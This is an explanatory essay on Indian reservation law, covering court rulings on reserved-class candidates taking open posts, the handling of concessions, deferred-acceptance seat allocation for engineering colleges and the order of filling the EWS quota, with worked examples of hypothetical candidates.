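Rajat Yadav, one of the excluded candidates, sued in the Rajasthan High Court in May 2023, and others followed. That September, two of the court's judges ruled against its administration and ordered it to draw up the open shortlist first, including reserved-class candidates who had used no special benefit, and then the lists for each reserved class. Excluded candidates who then qualified would get a new typing test. If no vacancies remained, appointees with lower marks would have to give up their posts.

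The order also shows that a cut-off can change when a recruiter corrects a list. The judges told the administration to include reserved-class candidates who had beaten the unreserved cut-off, but kept the limit of five candidates per post. Adding these candidates therefore pushes others off the list and raises the cut-off. In the example it rises from 200 to 250, so Divya, who beat only the old cut-off, gets her invitation through the OBC list. A program that treated the published 196.3451 as fixed would invite too many people.

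The administration appealed, but the Supreme Court of India ruled against it on 19 December in *Rajasthan High Court v. Rajat Yadav* (2025). In the judgment, published in Supreme Court Observer's *Reserved Candidates in General Category Seats* (2025), the Supreme Court praised the High Court's judges for correcting a situation in which "the High Court itself was found to contravene constitutional ideals". It also asked the High Court to avoid removing existing employees as far as possible.

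The administration had argued that candidates who take part in a selection cannot challenge its method after they fail. Indian courts usually accept this argument, called estoppel. The Supreme Court rejected it here because the candidates could not have known about the problem in advance. The advertisement had announced separate lists for each category, but not that reserved-class candidates would be left off the general list even if they outscored people on it.

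It also argued that these candidates would get a "double benefit" by migrating to the open list after the written test and again in the final ranking. The judges replied that a candidate who beats the open cut-off both times has not used the reservation. If she does badly in the typing test, she can still compete for her own class's posts, so Bina could start on the open shortlist and finish in the OBC post.

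The administration mainly argued that migration happens only when the recruiter draws up the final list. It cited *Chattar Singh*, a 1996 judgment about an examination in Rajasthan whose preliminary marks did not count towards the final ranking. The Supreme Court treated the clerks differently for two reasons. First, their written test carried three quarters of the total marks, so it was a substantial part of the selection. Second, a reserved-class candidate who reaches the open list on her marks has not migrated, because everyone starts as a candidate for the open posts.

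These reasons lead to different rules for other recruitments. If the ruling rests on the weight of the test, recruiters may still keep separate shortlists after a preliminary test that does not count towards the final ranking. If it rests on everyone starting as an open candidate, they must not keep separate shortlists even then. The judges said they had no reason to differ from *Chattar Singh*, but they also described the treatment of reserved-class candidates after a "screening" test in general terms.

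Agrawal (2026) reports in *Meritorious Reserved Candidates Must Be Adjusted In Unreserved Category At Screening Stage* that the Allahabad High Court has since applied the rule to preliminary and screening tests. This is the better view, since a candidate wrongly excluded at this stage loses her chance of a job whether or not her marks count later.

The Supreme Court limited its ruling in two ways. Recruitment rules may provide otherwise if they are constitutional, and none of the candidates in the case had used a concession. They had all scored above 196, while the general pass mark was 150.

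### What counts as a concession

Recruiters often let members of reserved classes apply at an older age, pay a lower fee or pass with lower marks. Some of these candidates outscore the people who win open posts. Under a 1998 memorandum from the Department of Personnel & Training, a candidate selected for a central government job using "a relaxed standard" counts against the reserved posts and cannot take an open one. The memorandum's list of standards that may be relaxed includes age limits, experience and the number of attempts, and ends with "etc."

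The Supreme Court of India's *Union of India v. Sajib Roy* (2025) concerned OBC candidates who had applied to become constables in central forces such as the Border Security Force. The upper age limit was 23, but OBC candidates could be up to three years older, and these candidates had all needed the extra years. Their marks were too low for the OBC posts but higher than those of the last candidates selected for open posts.

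They relied on *Jitendra Kumar Singh*, a 2010 judgment in which the Court had allowed such candidates to take open posts in Uttar Pradesh. The Court had reasoned that a higher age limit only lets someone compete and adds nothing to her marks. In *Sajib Roy*, it held that the 2010 decision depended on Uttar Pradesh's own instructions, which made a candidate's use of a relaxation "immaterial". The 1998 memorandum had the opposite effect, so the constables lost.

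If the recruitment rules or the job notification bar candidates who used an age or fee relaxation from open posts, the bar applies. Otherwise, such a candidate may take an open post if they outscore the last person selected for one.

There is a good argument for such a bar. A general-category candidate aged 25 could not apply for the constables' posts. If an OBC candidate of the same age could win an open post, that post would be open to 25-year-olds from some classes only. But the bar also means that a recruiter rejects someone with higher marks in the same examination, which the Court had said in *Saurav Yadav* (2020) could never be right. In *Sajib Roy*, the Court distinguished the earlier case because the women in it had used no special benefit and no rule had barred them. It did not decide whether the memorandum was fair, because the constables had not challenged its validity.

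#### Height and pass marks

On the day it decided *Sajib Roy*, the Court also decided two cases about lower height requirements, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Migration of Reserved Candidates to General Posts Turns on Nature of Relaxation* (2025). One concerned the recruitment of constables by the Railway Protection Force. Candidates had relied on a 2008 order that gave open posts to reserved-class candidates with high marks, but a 2009 order excluded anyone who had used a relaxation in age, physical measurements or pass marks. A 2013 directive applied the 2009 order "in partial modification" of the 2008 order. The Court held that the 2009 order prevailed where the two conflicted, so candidates who had used the lower height requirement could not take open posts.

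The other case concerned the Central Industrial Security Force. A Scheduled Tribe candidate with 366 marks had won an open post after qualifying under a lower height requirement. A general-category candidate with 363 marks, one below the cut-off, wanted the post and argued that the "etc." in the 1998 memorandum covered height. The Court rejected this argument and dismissed the appeal. It reasoned that a general word at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it, which were matters such as age and experience, not physical standards (LiveLaw, 2025).

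The Union Public Service Commission, which ran that selection, had pointed out that women also have a lower height requirement than men. If meeting that lower requirement counted as using a concession, few women could win an open post. This is a good reason to treat height differently from age, but it would apply equally to the railway force, where the written order required the opposite.

Lower pass marks affect merit more directly, but the outcome has again depended on the governing rules. In *Vikas Sankhala*, Rajasthan had lowered the pass mark for the reserved classes in a teachers' qualifying test, and the Supreme Court allowed candidates who had passed with the lower mark to take open posts. One of its reasons was that 20% of each candidate's test mark counted towards the final score, so someone who passed with 53 got 10.6 points and someone with 70 got 14. In 2019 the Court refused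 open posts in Delhi to candidates who had used a lower pass mark in a similar test, partly because the instructions there expressly barred them.

A lower pass mark in a preliminary examination can matter even if the marks don't affect the final ranking. In *Union of India v. G. Kiran* (Supreme Court of India, 2026), a Scheduled Caste candidate for the Indian Forest Service scored 247.18 in the preliminary examination, where the pass mark was 233 for Scheduled Caste candidates and 267 for general-category candidates. He finished 19th in the final ranking, and a general-category candidate who had met the general pass mark finished 37th. Both got jobs, but they disputed a single open vacancy in Karnataka.

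Under the examination rules, reserved-class candidates are counted outside their class's quota only if they used no relaxation "at any stage of the examination". In January 2026 the Court ruled against the higher-ranked candidate. According to LiveLaw, it held that someone who has taken a relaxation cannot be considered for unreserved vacancies.

That ruling matters for candidates in Divya's position. When the open shortlist is filled first, she reaches the typing test with 230 marks, although the open list closed at 250. Suppose she finishes with the highest total, 300, while Anil has 290 and Bina 285. If no rule bars her from the open post, she takes it and Bina takes the OBC post. Under a rule like the forest service's, Anil takes the open post and Divya the OBC post, so Bina gets no post because of how Divya reached the typing test.

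The illustration in *Rajat Yadav* doesn't cover this, because it is about a candidate who was already on the open shortlist. The 1998 memorandum may cover it, because one of its examples of a relaxed standard is an "extended zone of consideration", which could describe an OBC shortlist with a lower cut-off.

| Concession | Recruitment | Governing text | Open post allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher age limit | Uttar Pradesh, *Jitendra Kumar Singh* | relaxation "immaterial" | yes |
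| Higher age limit | Central constables, *Sajib Roy* | age listed in the 1998 memorandum | no |
| Lower height | Railway Protection Force | physical measurements listed in the 2009 order | no |
| Lower height | Central Industrial Security Force | height not listed in the 1998 memorandum | yes |
| Lower pass mark | Rajasthan teachers, *Vikas Sankhala* | no bar on this concession | yes |
| Lower pass mark | Indian Forest Service, *G. Kiran* | no relaxation "at any stage" | no |

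A rule can also treat fee concessions differently from age concessions. A Rajasthan circular of 2008 barred candidates from open posts for using an age concession but not for paying a lower examination fee. Without such an exception, an applicant who could afford the full fee might lose an open post by accepting the discount, so she would need to know the rule before applying.

The Calcutta High Court held in August 2026 that a relaxed standard in the personality test does not bar reserved candidates from the open category if the rules allow them to move there on merit (Singh, 2026, *Relaxation In Personality Test Won't Bar Reserved Candidates From Open Category*).

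### One employer, two results

The body that runs most of India's airports won two cases in early 2026 over who could fill open posts. In January it defended giving open posts to reserved-class candidates with high marks. In February it defended refusing open posts to former soldiers who had outscored other candidates but, unlike the candidates in the January case, had used a concession.

In the Supreme Court of India's *Airport Authority of India v. Sham Krishna B* (2026), the claimant was a general-category candidate for a fire service post. The Authority had advertised 245 posts in 2013, 122 of them unreserved. It filled all 122 on marks, some of them with reserved-class candidates. It filled only 10 of the 78 OBC posts and 4 of the 23 Scheduled Tribe posts. Sham Krishna argued that the unreserved posts were for general-category candidates only, and that there was no reason to move reserved-class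 candidates out of reserved posts when so many of those were empty.

The Kerala High Court had ordered the Authority to appoint him. The Supreme Court reversed that order, citing *Rajat Yadav*. The reserved-class candidates in the open posts had higher marks and had used no concession.

The Authority left 87 posts empty while 27 qualified candidates, 21 of them on the unreserved panel, remained on a waiting list. It could have hired more people by counting some of the reserved-class candidates who won open posts against their own classes' empty posts. But that would have treated the open posts as a quota for the general category, and empty reserved posts can often carry over to a later recruitment.

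In *Gaurav Verma v. Airport Authority of India* (2026), three former soldiers had scored 59, 60 and 65 in a written examination. The cut-off was 59 for unreserved posts but 66 for former soldiers. The men were about 38, so they had needed the age concession for former soldiers because the general limit was 30. As in Rajasthan, a protected group had a higher cut-off than everyone else, but here the Delhi High Court accepted the concession as a lawful reason for the Authority to refuse to consider the men for ordinary unreserved posts.

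The judge relied on a September 2025 letter from the Department of Personnel & Training. According to the letter, a former soldier who has used age relaxation can be considered only for posts reserved for former soldiers. The ruling is less secure than *Sajib Roy*, because the letter came seven months after the advertisement. The 1998 memorandum, which the Authority also cited, is about Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and OBCs. The petitioners argued that no existing rule barred them, but the judge treated the letter as clarifying the government's position.

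The ruling also turns the horizontal quota from a minimum into a maximum for former soldiers above the general age limit, who can now win only the posts in that quota. The judge replied that the rules on horizontal quotas determine how to count selected people, not who is eligible. That distinction is reasonable, and former soldiers under 30 can still compete for every open post.

### What now decides the matter

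After these rulings, a recruiter has to work through three steps:

1. List every concession on offer and find out whether the recruitment rules, the advertisement or the government instructions in force bar people who use it from open posts.
2. Record which concessions each candidate needed at each stage. An OBC candidate aged 22 could have applied for the constables' posts without the higher age limit, so she did not need it.
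3. Let everyone who needed no barred concession compete for the open posts from the first shortlist onwards. The others compete only for the posts held for their class or group.

Sönmez and Yenmez's formula for the open posts, mg(I), uses I, the set of all applicants. For vertical classes, a bar only requires replacing I with E, the set of applicants who needed no barred concession. The constables in *Sajib Roy* then have no justified envy, because they were not eligible for the open posts. The formula needs a further adjustment for the former soldiers, who can hold the open posts guaranteed to their group but no other open posts. A program therefore has to record eligibility for each kind of post separately.

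The second step depends on facts that a list of marks and classes does not contain. In August 2026 the Supreme Court had to ask whether candidates for Jharkhand's civil service had used any relaxation, according to the Free Press Journal's *Supreme Court On Reservation* (2026). Litigation over age limits has also continued since *Sajib Roy*. In October 2026, the Hindi news site Jagran reported that the central government had appealed to the Supreme Court again, over an OBC candidate from Tripura who had used the higher age limit and scored above the general cut-off.

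## Posts that are not alike: civil service and engineering college allocation

In Jharkhand's sixth civil service examination, a Scheduled Caste candidate named Chandan scored 611 marks out of 1,150 and won an open post in the state's Information Service. According to Free Press Journal, some reserved-class candidates with lower marks got the Administrative Service, which Chandan had wanted. He would have had no complaint if all the posts had been alike, but his higher marks had left him with a worse job.

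Indian officials call someone in Chandan's position a meritorious reserved candidate. The courts have had to decide whether such a candidate may exchange an open post for a better one reserved for his class, and who then gets the post he leaves. *Constitutional Implementation of Affirmative Action Policies in India* (Sönmez and Yenmez, 2022) counts 28 Supreme Court cases and 670 High Court cases related to these moves. It also cites press figures for the central civil services from 2008 to 2017 and calculates from them that about 18% of open posts first went to meritorious reserved candidates.

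The Supreme Court settled the right to move from open to reserved posts in *Anurag Patel v. U.P. Public Service Commission* (2004). After an examination in 1990, Uttar Pradesh had to fill 358 posts of various kinds. Candidates chose among the open posts in order of marks, and those choices were final. The remaining reserved-class candidates then chose among the posts reserved for their classes. Two backward-class candidates ranked 13th and 14th became sales tax officers, while others ranked 38th, 72nd and 97th became deputy collectors, a job all five preferred. The High Court ordered the state to assign the posts again and let the higher scorers within the class choose first, and the Supreme Court agreed.

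### Who gets the vacated post

An example from Sönmez and Yenmez, with names and services added, shows why the other question is harder. Every candidate ranks the three services in the same order: Administrative, Police, Revenue. Each service has one open post, and Administrative also has one reserved for Scheduled Castes. The candidates, from highest to lowest marks, are Girish, Hema, Ishan, Jaya and Karan. Hema and Jaya belong to Scheduled Castes, and the others to the general category.

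The Union Public Service Commission, which recruits for the central civil services, used a procedure that works like this:

1. Candidates take the open posts in order of marks. Girish gets Administrative, Hema gets Police and Ishan gets Revenue. Girish and Ishan cannot change their posts later.
2. Scheduled Caste candidates, including Hema, take their class's posts in order of marks. Hema gets the Administrative post.
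3. Hema keeps the better of her two posts, which leaves the open Police post empty.
4. The best general-category candidate on the waiting list takes the empty post. That is Karan.

Hema now has the post she deserves, but Ishan has a worse post than Karan despite having higher marks than him. Jaya also outranks Karan but has no post. If Jaya had hidden her caste, she would have been first on the general waiting list and won the Police post.

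A second round of moves would give Ishan the Police post, and a third would give Jaya the Revenue post he leaves. With more services and candidates, each move can lead to others, so no fixed number of rounds is always enough.

In *Union of India v. Ramesh Ram* (2010), five Supreme Court judges upheld the Commission's procedure. The case was begun by OBC candidates on the waiting list who got no post and argued that higher-scoring OBC candidates should stay in their open posts and leave the reserved ones to others. A tribunal in Chennai allowed the higher scorers to move, as long as this did not reduce the posts reserved for their class. The Madras High Court then struck down the rule that let them move. The Supreme Court restored it and held that a candidate who moves counts towards her class's quota, and that the open posts left behind "will be offered to general category candidates".

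The judges relied on the principle that, within a class, the higher scorer chooses first. Sönmez and Yenmez point out that the procedure breaks this principle, since Ishan and Karan are both general-category candidates.

For medical colleges, the Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Ritesh R. Sah v. Y.L. Yamul* (1996), the main authority, and spelled out the details in *Tripurari Sharan v. Ranjit Kumar Yadav* (2018). A student who moves to a reserved seat still counts as an open admission, and the open seat she leaves goes to the reserved-class student who lost a place because of her move. Under this rule, Jaya in the example gets the Police post, because Hema took the reserved Administrative post that Jaya would otherwise have had. The table compares both rulings with repeated moves.

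| Marks | Candidate | Civil service rule (*Ramesh Ram*) | Medical college rule (*Tripurari Sharan*) | Moves repeated until no one has a better claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Girish, general category | Administrative | Administrative | Administrative |
| 2 | Hema, Scheduled Caste | Administrative (reserved) | Administrative (reserved) | Administrative (reserved) |
| 3 | Ishan, general category | Revenue | Revenue | Police |
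| 4 | Jaya, Scheduled Caste | nothing | Police | Revenue |
| 5 | Karan, general category | Police | nothing | nothing |

The medical rule selects the right four people here but gives Ishan and Jaya each other's posts. It can also assign seats wrongly within a class. In another of Sönmez and Yenmez's examples, two reserved-class students both want the seat that a third has left at a smaller college. The one with lower marks gets it, because she is the one who lost her place at the larger college.

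The Patna High Court, whose decision the Supreme Court upheld in *Tripurari Sharan*, reasoned that jobs and medical seats need different rules because jobs differ in pay, status and promotion, while every medical student gets the same benefit from admission. Sönmez and Yenmez reply that if all medical seats were equally good, no student would need to move. The objection is fair, because the students in these cases were moving to colleges they preferred.

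### The Jharkhand case

The Jharkhand High Court refused in 2023 to order better posts for Chandan and the other petitioners. In the Supreme Court of India's *Chandan versus The State of Jharkhand & Ors* (2026), two judges sided with them on 11 August. Calling the law "quite settled", they held that a reserved-class candidate placed in the open category is entitled to a better reserved post ahead of a lower-scoring candidate from the reserved category. The other side said that the petitioners had used a relaxed standard, which could have changed the outcome of the case, but the judges found nothing to support the claim. The state and its Public Service Commission asked for six weeks to file an affidavit on the point.

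The judges did not decide what should happen to unreserved candidates when a reserved-class candidate goes back to a reserved post. *Ramesh Ram*, the ruling they cited, covers part of this by giving the vacated posts to general-category candidates, but it doesn't cover people who have been working in the disputed posts for years.

The judges listed the case for 25 August, and the main order came on 1 December. The Avenue Mail's *Supreme Court orders fresh JPSC merit list within 90 days* (2026) reports that the Commission must revise the results within 90 days. Petitioners who make the new list will get appointments. Officers left off it will keep their jobs for three months while the state government decides their future.

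This will be the third list for 326 posts advertised in October 2016. The Commission published the first in April 2020, and the High Court cancelled it in June 2021. The second list, in March 2022, kept only 266 of the 326 people originally selected.

Candidates who qualify under the new list can gain from it only if they went to court, so a program that recalculated the results would need a record of who had sued.

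The petitioners' two main demands can also conflict. According to the Avenue Mail, they wanted high-scoring reserved-class candidates to count in the general list, which would free reserved posts for others. They also objected that high scorers had got worse services than people with lower marks. Under *Ramesh Ram*, a high scorer who moves to a better reserved post counts against the quota, so giving that candidate the better post means it no longer frees a reserved post for someone else. Under the medical college rule, the same candidate could take the reserved post and still count as an open selection. The Avenue Mail's account of the December order does not mention who gets an open post that a petitioner leaves.

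### Letting candidates apply in turn

The Chennai tribunal in *Ramesh Ram* had advised the government to publish one final result, because announcing the results in two phases had become the "primary cause for the litigation". Sönmez and Yenmez suspect that the government ignored this advice because it didn't know how to calculate such a result.

Their solution is deferred acceptance, an algorithm that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Candidates apply to institutions in order of preference, and each institution holds its offers provisionally until the end:

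1. Every candidate applies to her first choice. Each institution uses its choice rule to decide which applicants to hold, and rejects the rest.
2. Each rejected candidate applies to her next choice. The institution applies its choice rule again, this time to the people it was holding and the new applicants together, and rejects anyone who no longer qualifies.
3. This repeats until there are no new rejections, or the rejected candidates have nowhere left to apply. The provisional offers then become final.

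For the choice rule, Sönmez and Yenmez use their two-step rule from the section on candidates with two traits.

In the example, all five candidates first apply to Administrative, which holds Girish for the open post and Hema for the reserved one. Ishan, Jaya and Karan then apply to Police, which holds Ishan. Jaya and Karan apply to Revenue, which holds Jaya. This matches the table's last column, and nobody has had to migrate. Hema never occupies the Police post, because the algorithm considers her for both kinds of Administrative post first.

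#### What the economists prove

Sönmez and Yenmez carry over their four axioms with one main change. When posts are identical, only a person without a post can object to someone else having one, but when posts differ, a person who has a post can also object if she prefers someone else's.

As before, let C(p, v) be the people selected for posts of category v at institution p, and let n(p, v, S) be the number of guaranteed posts there that a group S can fill. There is no justified envy if n(p, v, C(p, v) − i + j) < n(p, v, C(p, v)) for every i in C(p, v) and every j who is eligible for category v, prefers p to what she has, and has higher marks than i at p. In other words, replacing i with such a j must reduce the number of guaranteed posts that can be filled.

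The axiom on vertical reservations now applies to each institution separately. Hema may use the reserved Administrative post because her marks do not win her the open one in that service, even though she could have won an open post in Police. Sönmez and Yenmez also require that nobody gets a post she would rather refuse.

These five axioms no longer determine a single result. Suppose two offices have one open post each. The Delhi office must give its post to a woman if one wants it, and the Mumbai office must give its post to a disabled person if one wants it. Leela, a woman with the highest marks, prefers Mumbai. Manoj, a disabled man, prefers Delhi. Every axiom is satisfied whether both get their first choice or both get their second. The first result fills neither guarantee, while the second fills both but leaves Leela and Manoj worse off.

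Deferred acceptance gives them their first choices. Sönmez and Yenmez prove more generally that every candidate likes her result under this method at least as well as under any other method that satisfies the five axioms, and that for some sets of preferences at least one candidate likes it better. They also prove that it is the only method that satisfies the axioms and is strategy-proof, meaning no candidate can do better by submitting a false list of preferences.

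The quotas can still prevent a swap that everyone involved wants. Suppose Naveen, a disabled man with the lowest marks, also applies, and would take either post but prefers Delhi. Leela can no longer have Mumbai, because Naveen wants that post too and would fill its guarantee. The only result that satisfies the axioms puts Leela in Delhi and Manoj in Mumbai. Both would like to swap, and Naveen has no post either way, but a swap would give him a valid claim to the Mumbai post.

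#### Legal and practical objections

The legal case for this method depends on Sönmez and Yenmez's assumption that the principles of *Saurav Yadav* (2020), which concerned identical constables' posts, also apply when posts differ. The assumption has some support, because the judges wrote about merit in public employment in general terms. But *Ramesh Ram* came from a larger bench, and a candidate in Karan's position could cite its sentence about offering vacated posts to the general category. An official could answer that deferred acceptance leaves no vacated posts to offer. That answer seems right, since the five judges in *Ramesh Ram* approved the Commission's procedure without forbidding others. But when Sönmez and Yenmez wrote in 2022, they knew of no court that had endorsed deferred acceptance.

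They also assume that candidates care only about which institution they join, not whether the post is open or reserved. Aygün and Turhan (2020) dispute this. They cite a survey at one Indian Institute of Technology in which 21% of Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe students found their fellow students' attitudes hostile, compared with none of the general-category students. Some students may therefore prefer an open seat, even at a college they like less.

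Suppose a Scheduled Tribe student prefers college A to college B, but would rather have an open seat at B than a reserved one at A. If she declares her category and lists A first, the algorithm tries an open seat at A and then a reserved one there, and it never reaches B if she qualifies for either. If she hides her category, it tries only open seats, so she may get the open seat at B. Aygün and Turhan would let applicants rank each combination of college and type of seat. This would solve her problem but make the list longer, and a court would have to accept that a candidate can turn down a reserved seat without losing her place in the queue for the next open one.

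### Engineering colleges

India has used deferred acceptance for engineering admissions since 2015. Baswana, Chakrabarti, Chandran and colleagues designed the system and describe it in *Joint Seat Allocation 2018* (2019). In 2018 the system allocated about 39,000 seats at 100 institutes, including the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) and the National Institutes of Technology (NITs).

Before 2015, the IITs and the other central institutes ran separate admissions processes. Several hundred candidates a year received a seat from each, and the seat they didn't use often stayed empty until after classes had begun. Some candidates also refused a seat and later saw someone with a lower rank get the course they had wanted. In the joint system, each candidate submits one list of courses and gets at most one seat. Vacancies fell substantially at the IITs and by less at the other institutes.

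Combining the two processes created a problem unrelated to quotas, because the institutes rank candidates by different examinations. Baswana and colleagues illustrate it with three candidates and one seat each at an IIT, an NIT and an architecture school. Each institution's top-ranked candidate likes it least, and its bottom-ranked candidate likes it most. An allocation is fair if nobody loses a seat to someone ranked lower on that institution's list. Giving all three candidates their first choice, their second or their last would pass this test, so an instruction to produce a fair allocation permits three different results. Deferred acceptance always finds the fair allocation that every candidate likes best, if the candidates do the applying.

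#### Turning quotas into preference lists

The designers split every course into eight of what they call virtual programs, instead of writing a choice rule for each college: open, OBC, Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe seats, each with and without a disability quota. The software then expands each candidate's list of courses into a list of virtual programs. A Scheduled Caste candidate without a disability who lists electrical engineering at an IIT applies first for an open seat there and then for a Scheduled Caste seat. The software moves to the next course on her list only if she gets neither.

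This prevents the problem in *Anurag Patel*, because a reserved-class candidate never has to take an open seat in a worse course while her class's seats in a better one go to people with lower marks. It also makes many rule changes easy to implement. For example, where seats depend on a student's home state, the designers use a longer preference table and leave the core of the algorithm unchanged.

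Aygün and Turhan explain in *How to De-Reserves Reserves* (2021) that the software handles unfilled OBC seats with the backward transfer described in the section on OBC cut-offs, rerunning deferred acceptance for all candidates until no seats are left to convert. Sönmez and Yenmez's uniqueness proof does not apply here because they assume that a class's unfilled posts stay reserved for it.

All of these runs happen within one of several rounds of admissions. After each round, candidates take their documents to a reporting centre, where they can accept the seat as final, keep it while hoping for a better one, or give it up. Officials sometimes find that a candidate has declared the wrong class, and other candidates become eligible late because an examination board has raised their school marks. Simply rerunning the allocation with the corrected data could take a seat from someone who had already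 accepted it.

The designers prevent this by recording the lowest rank admitted to each kind of seat. In later rounds, a college cannot refuse that kind of seat to anyone with that rank or better, even if it has to create an extra one. Colleges also add seats for some candidates with tied ranks, for foreign students and for certain children of military personnel killed in operations. From 2018 they added seats for women on courses with too few of them, without reducing the number available to everyone else. A recruiter with a fixed number of posts usually cannot settle a conflict by adding more.

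#### Testing

The designers wrote validation modules to check that each allocation follows the official admission rules. Some check the result for each candidate and others for each course. The designers also recorded the methods they had rejected for the women's seats and the drawbacks of those methods. For the 2015 version of the rule on soldiers' children, they had to write a procedure to detect what they call a race condition, where the result depends on the order in which a program handles things.

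In *On seat allocation problem with multiple merit lists*, outside researchers Singh and Saxena (2020) propose an algorithm they consider simpler, which does not directly use deferred acceptance. They describe the official system's treatment of extra seats as "ad hoc heuristics". A second program based on another algorithm can be a useful check, but only if both programs are meant to find the same allocation. In the three-candidate example, two programs could each produce a fair allocation and still disagree about every seat.

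#### The disability quota

Sönmez and Yenmez argue that the system breaks the law in its treatment of disabled candidates. A disabled general-category candidate applies for an open disability seat only if she fails to get an ordinary open seat. If she gets an ordinary seat on her marks, the disability seat remains for someone else, as it would under a vertical quota. But under the 1992 judgment in *Indra Sawhney*, the disability quota is horizontal, so she should count towards it.

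Suppose a course has two ordinary open seats and one open disability seat. The applicants ranked first and fourth are disabled, and those ranked second and third are not. The engineering system gives the two ordinary open seats to the first two applicants and the disability seat to the fourth. Under a minimum guarantee, the applicant ranked first would fill the disability quota, so the applicant ranked third would get the last seat.

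Baswana and colleagues took the order from the official admission rules, which place the ordinary open seat ahead of the disability seat. They call this sequence "very important" and treat the reasons behind the categories as outside their subject. If the order was unlawful, the error was in the rules the designers received, and a validation module based on those rules could not have detected it. A small change would have corrected it. If disabled candidates applied for the disability seat before the ordinary seat within each class, the same algorithm would give a minimum guarantee, apart from the handling of unfilled disability seats.

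In 2018, the rules already let disabled candidates from every class compete for the open disability seats, two years before *Saurav Yadav* required the same for women's posts.

The law has since moved towards the designers' order. Under the Supreme Court's rulings of September 2025 and April 2026 (described in the first section), disabled candidates who win on merit do not use up the quota. The policy that the Court endorsed in April covers government jobs, but its reason also applies to college seats, since counting merit winners towards the quota would deprive a second disabled person of a place in both cases. On this view, the fourth-ranked applicant should get the last seat, as in the engineering system. An official who adopted Sönmez and Yenmez's method today would have to change its choice rule for disabled candidates, but would still count women who win on merit towards the women's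 minimum.

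## The quota for economically weaker sections: exclusion or order of filling

Before 2019 nobody could belong to two vertical classes, so after filling the open posts, a recruiter could fill the posts for Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes (OBCs) in any order and select the same people. In 2019 Parliament created a class defined by income. It would have overlapped with the others, but Parliament excluded everyone they already covered. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion in 2022, with the majority reasoning that the new quota could not work without it. Two economists replied that the quota could work without the exclusion, but that its effect would then depend on the order in which recruiters filled the posts.

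### The amendment

The 103rd Amendment, which took effect on 14 January 2019, added one clause to the Constitution on college admissions and another on public jobs. The Supreme Court of India's *Janhit Abhiyan versus Union of India* (2022) sets out both. The jobs clause lets the state reserve posts for economically weaker sections (EWS) "other than the classes mentioned in clause (4)", the clause that permits the three older quotas. The new quota is "in addition to the existing reservation" and may not exceed 10% of posts. The amendment permits this quota but does not require it, and it lets the government define the class by family income and other signs of economic disadvantage.

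The government explained that poor people outside the older classes, in the groups Indians often call the forward castes, could not compete with richer applicants and generally had no reservation to help them. A Scheduled Caste applicant from an equally poor family cannot get an EWS post, even if every Scheduled Caste post has gone to someone with higher marks.

### Three judges against two

Indian courts can strike down a constitutional amendment only if it damages the Constitution's "basic structure", the features that Parliament has no power to remove. The petitioners argued that equality was one of these features, and that the amendment denied help to many of India's poorest people because of their caste. The government's side replied that the excluded classes still had their own quotas. On 7 November 2022 the Supreme Court upheld the amendment by three votes to two.

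Justice Dinesh Maheshwari, in the majority, conceded that the complaint seemed at first to have some substance, since the excluded classes also include poor people. But he held that "exclusion is the vital requisite to provide benefit to the target group". Without it, he wrote, classes that already had quotas would gain an "extra or excessive advantage". This became known as the double-benefit argument. Justice Bela Trivedi added that treating unequal groups equally would violate equality.

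The new quota also raised the total reserved share to 59.5%, above the 50% limit set in 1992. The Hindu reports that Maheshwari called the limit "not inflexible" and held that it applied only to the older quotas.

Justice Ravindra Bhat dissented, joined by Chief Justice Uday Lalit. Bhat wrote that the Court had for the first time approved "an avowedly exclusionary and discriminatory principle". In his view, the older quotas compensate people for social stigma, which is no reason to deny them help with poverty. He also objected that the exclusion confines poor Scheduled Caste applicants to their own 15% quota and denies them the chance to move to one based on deprivation alone. Supreme Court Observer's *EWS Reservation Judgment* adds that the dissenters thought breaking the 50% limit would lead to further breaches.

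### Two orders, two quotas

On the last day of the hearings, G. Mohan Gopal, who represented the petitioners, proposed as a compromise that the Court keep the amendment but interpret it so that poor members of every class could compete for the EWS posts. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the amendment's words "other than". Sönmez and Ünver (2022), in *Market Design for Social Justice*, point out a different problem, which would remain even if Parliament rewrote the clause to allow this. An applicant could then belong to both Scheduled Castes and EWS, and no legal text specifies which quota recruiters should fill first. The 1992 judgment only requires them to fill the open posts before the vertical ones. The phrase "in addition to" settles the number of posts but not the order of filling them.

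Suppose six people apply for four posts: one open, one for Scheduled Castes and two for EWS. All six come from families under the income limit.

| Rank | Applicant | Current law | No exclusion, EWS posts last | No exclusion, EWS posts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pankaj, forward caste | open post | open post | open post |
| 2 | Rekha, Scheduled Caste | Scheduled Caste post | Scheduled Caste post | EWS post |
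| 3 | Sunil, Scheduled Caste | nothing | EWS post | EWS post |
| 4 | Uma, forward caste | EWS post | EWS post | nothing |
| 5 | Vijay, Scheduled Caste | nothing | nothing | Scheduled Caste post |
| 6 | Yamini, forward caste | EWS post | nothing | nothing |

Under current law Sunil gets no post, although he outranks both Uma and Yamini and his family is also under the income limit. If the law drops the exclusion and the recruiter fills the EWS posts last, the open post and the Scheduled Caste post go to the same people as before, and Sunil gets the EWS post that Yamini would have had. If the recruiter instead fills the EWS posts straight after the open post, Rekha and Sunil get both of them, which leaves the Scheduled Caste post for Vijay. Scheduled Caste applicants therefore get one post under current law, two if the EWS posts are filled last, and three if they are filled before the Scheduled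 Caste post.

Filling the EWS posts first has the same result here as abolishing the quota. If the two EWS posts were open, Pankaj, Rekha and Sunil would take the three open posts, and Vijay would get the Scheduled Caste post. The two results are the same whenever every applicant is under the income limit, because the EWS posts then go to the next highest scorers, whoever they are.

*Sequence of implementation, EWS quota outcomes* (Deshpande and Sönmez, 2022) cites a 2019 estimate by Ashwini Deshpande and Rajesh Ramachandran that more than 98% of the population falls below the income limit. Filling the EWS posts first would therefore make almost 10% of posts open again and bring the open share back to about 50.5%, its level before the amendment. The share of actual applicants who qualify may be lower than 98%, since the official test also limits property and people who compete for sought-after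 posts may be richer than average. Deshpande and Sönmez expect the richest 2% to matter little, because many may not apply to public institutions.

Both orders meet the three conditions that Sönmez and Ünver take from the 1992 judgment: no needlessly empty posts, no justified envy, and open posts for the highest scorers. When classes overlap, these conditions determine only who gets the open posts, so a program that checked them would approve both lists.

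### Three policies without the exclusion

Sönmez and Ünver describe three ways to run the quota without the exclusion and match two of them to the two sides of the Court.

#### EWS posts last

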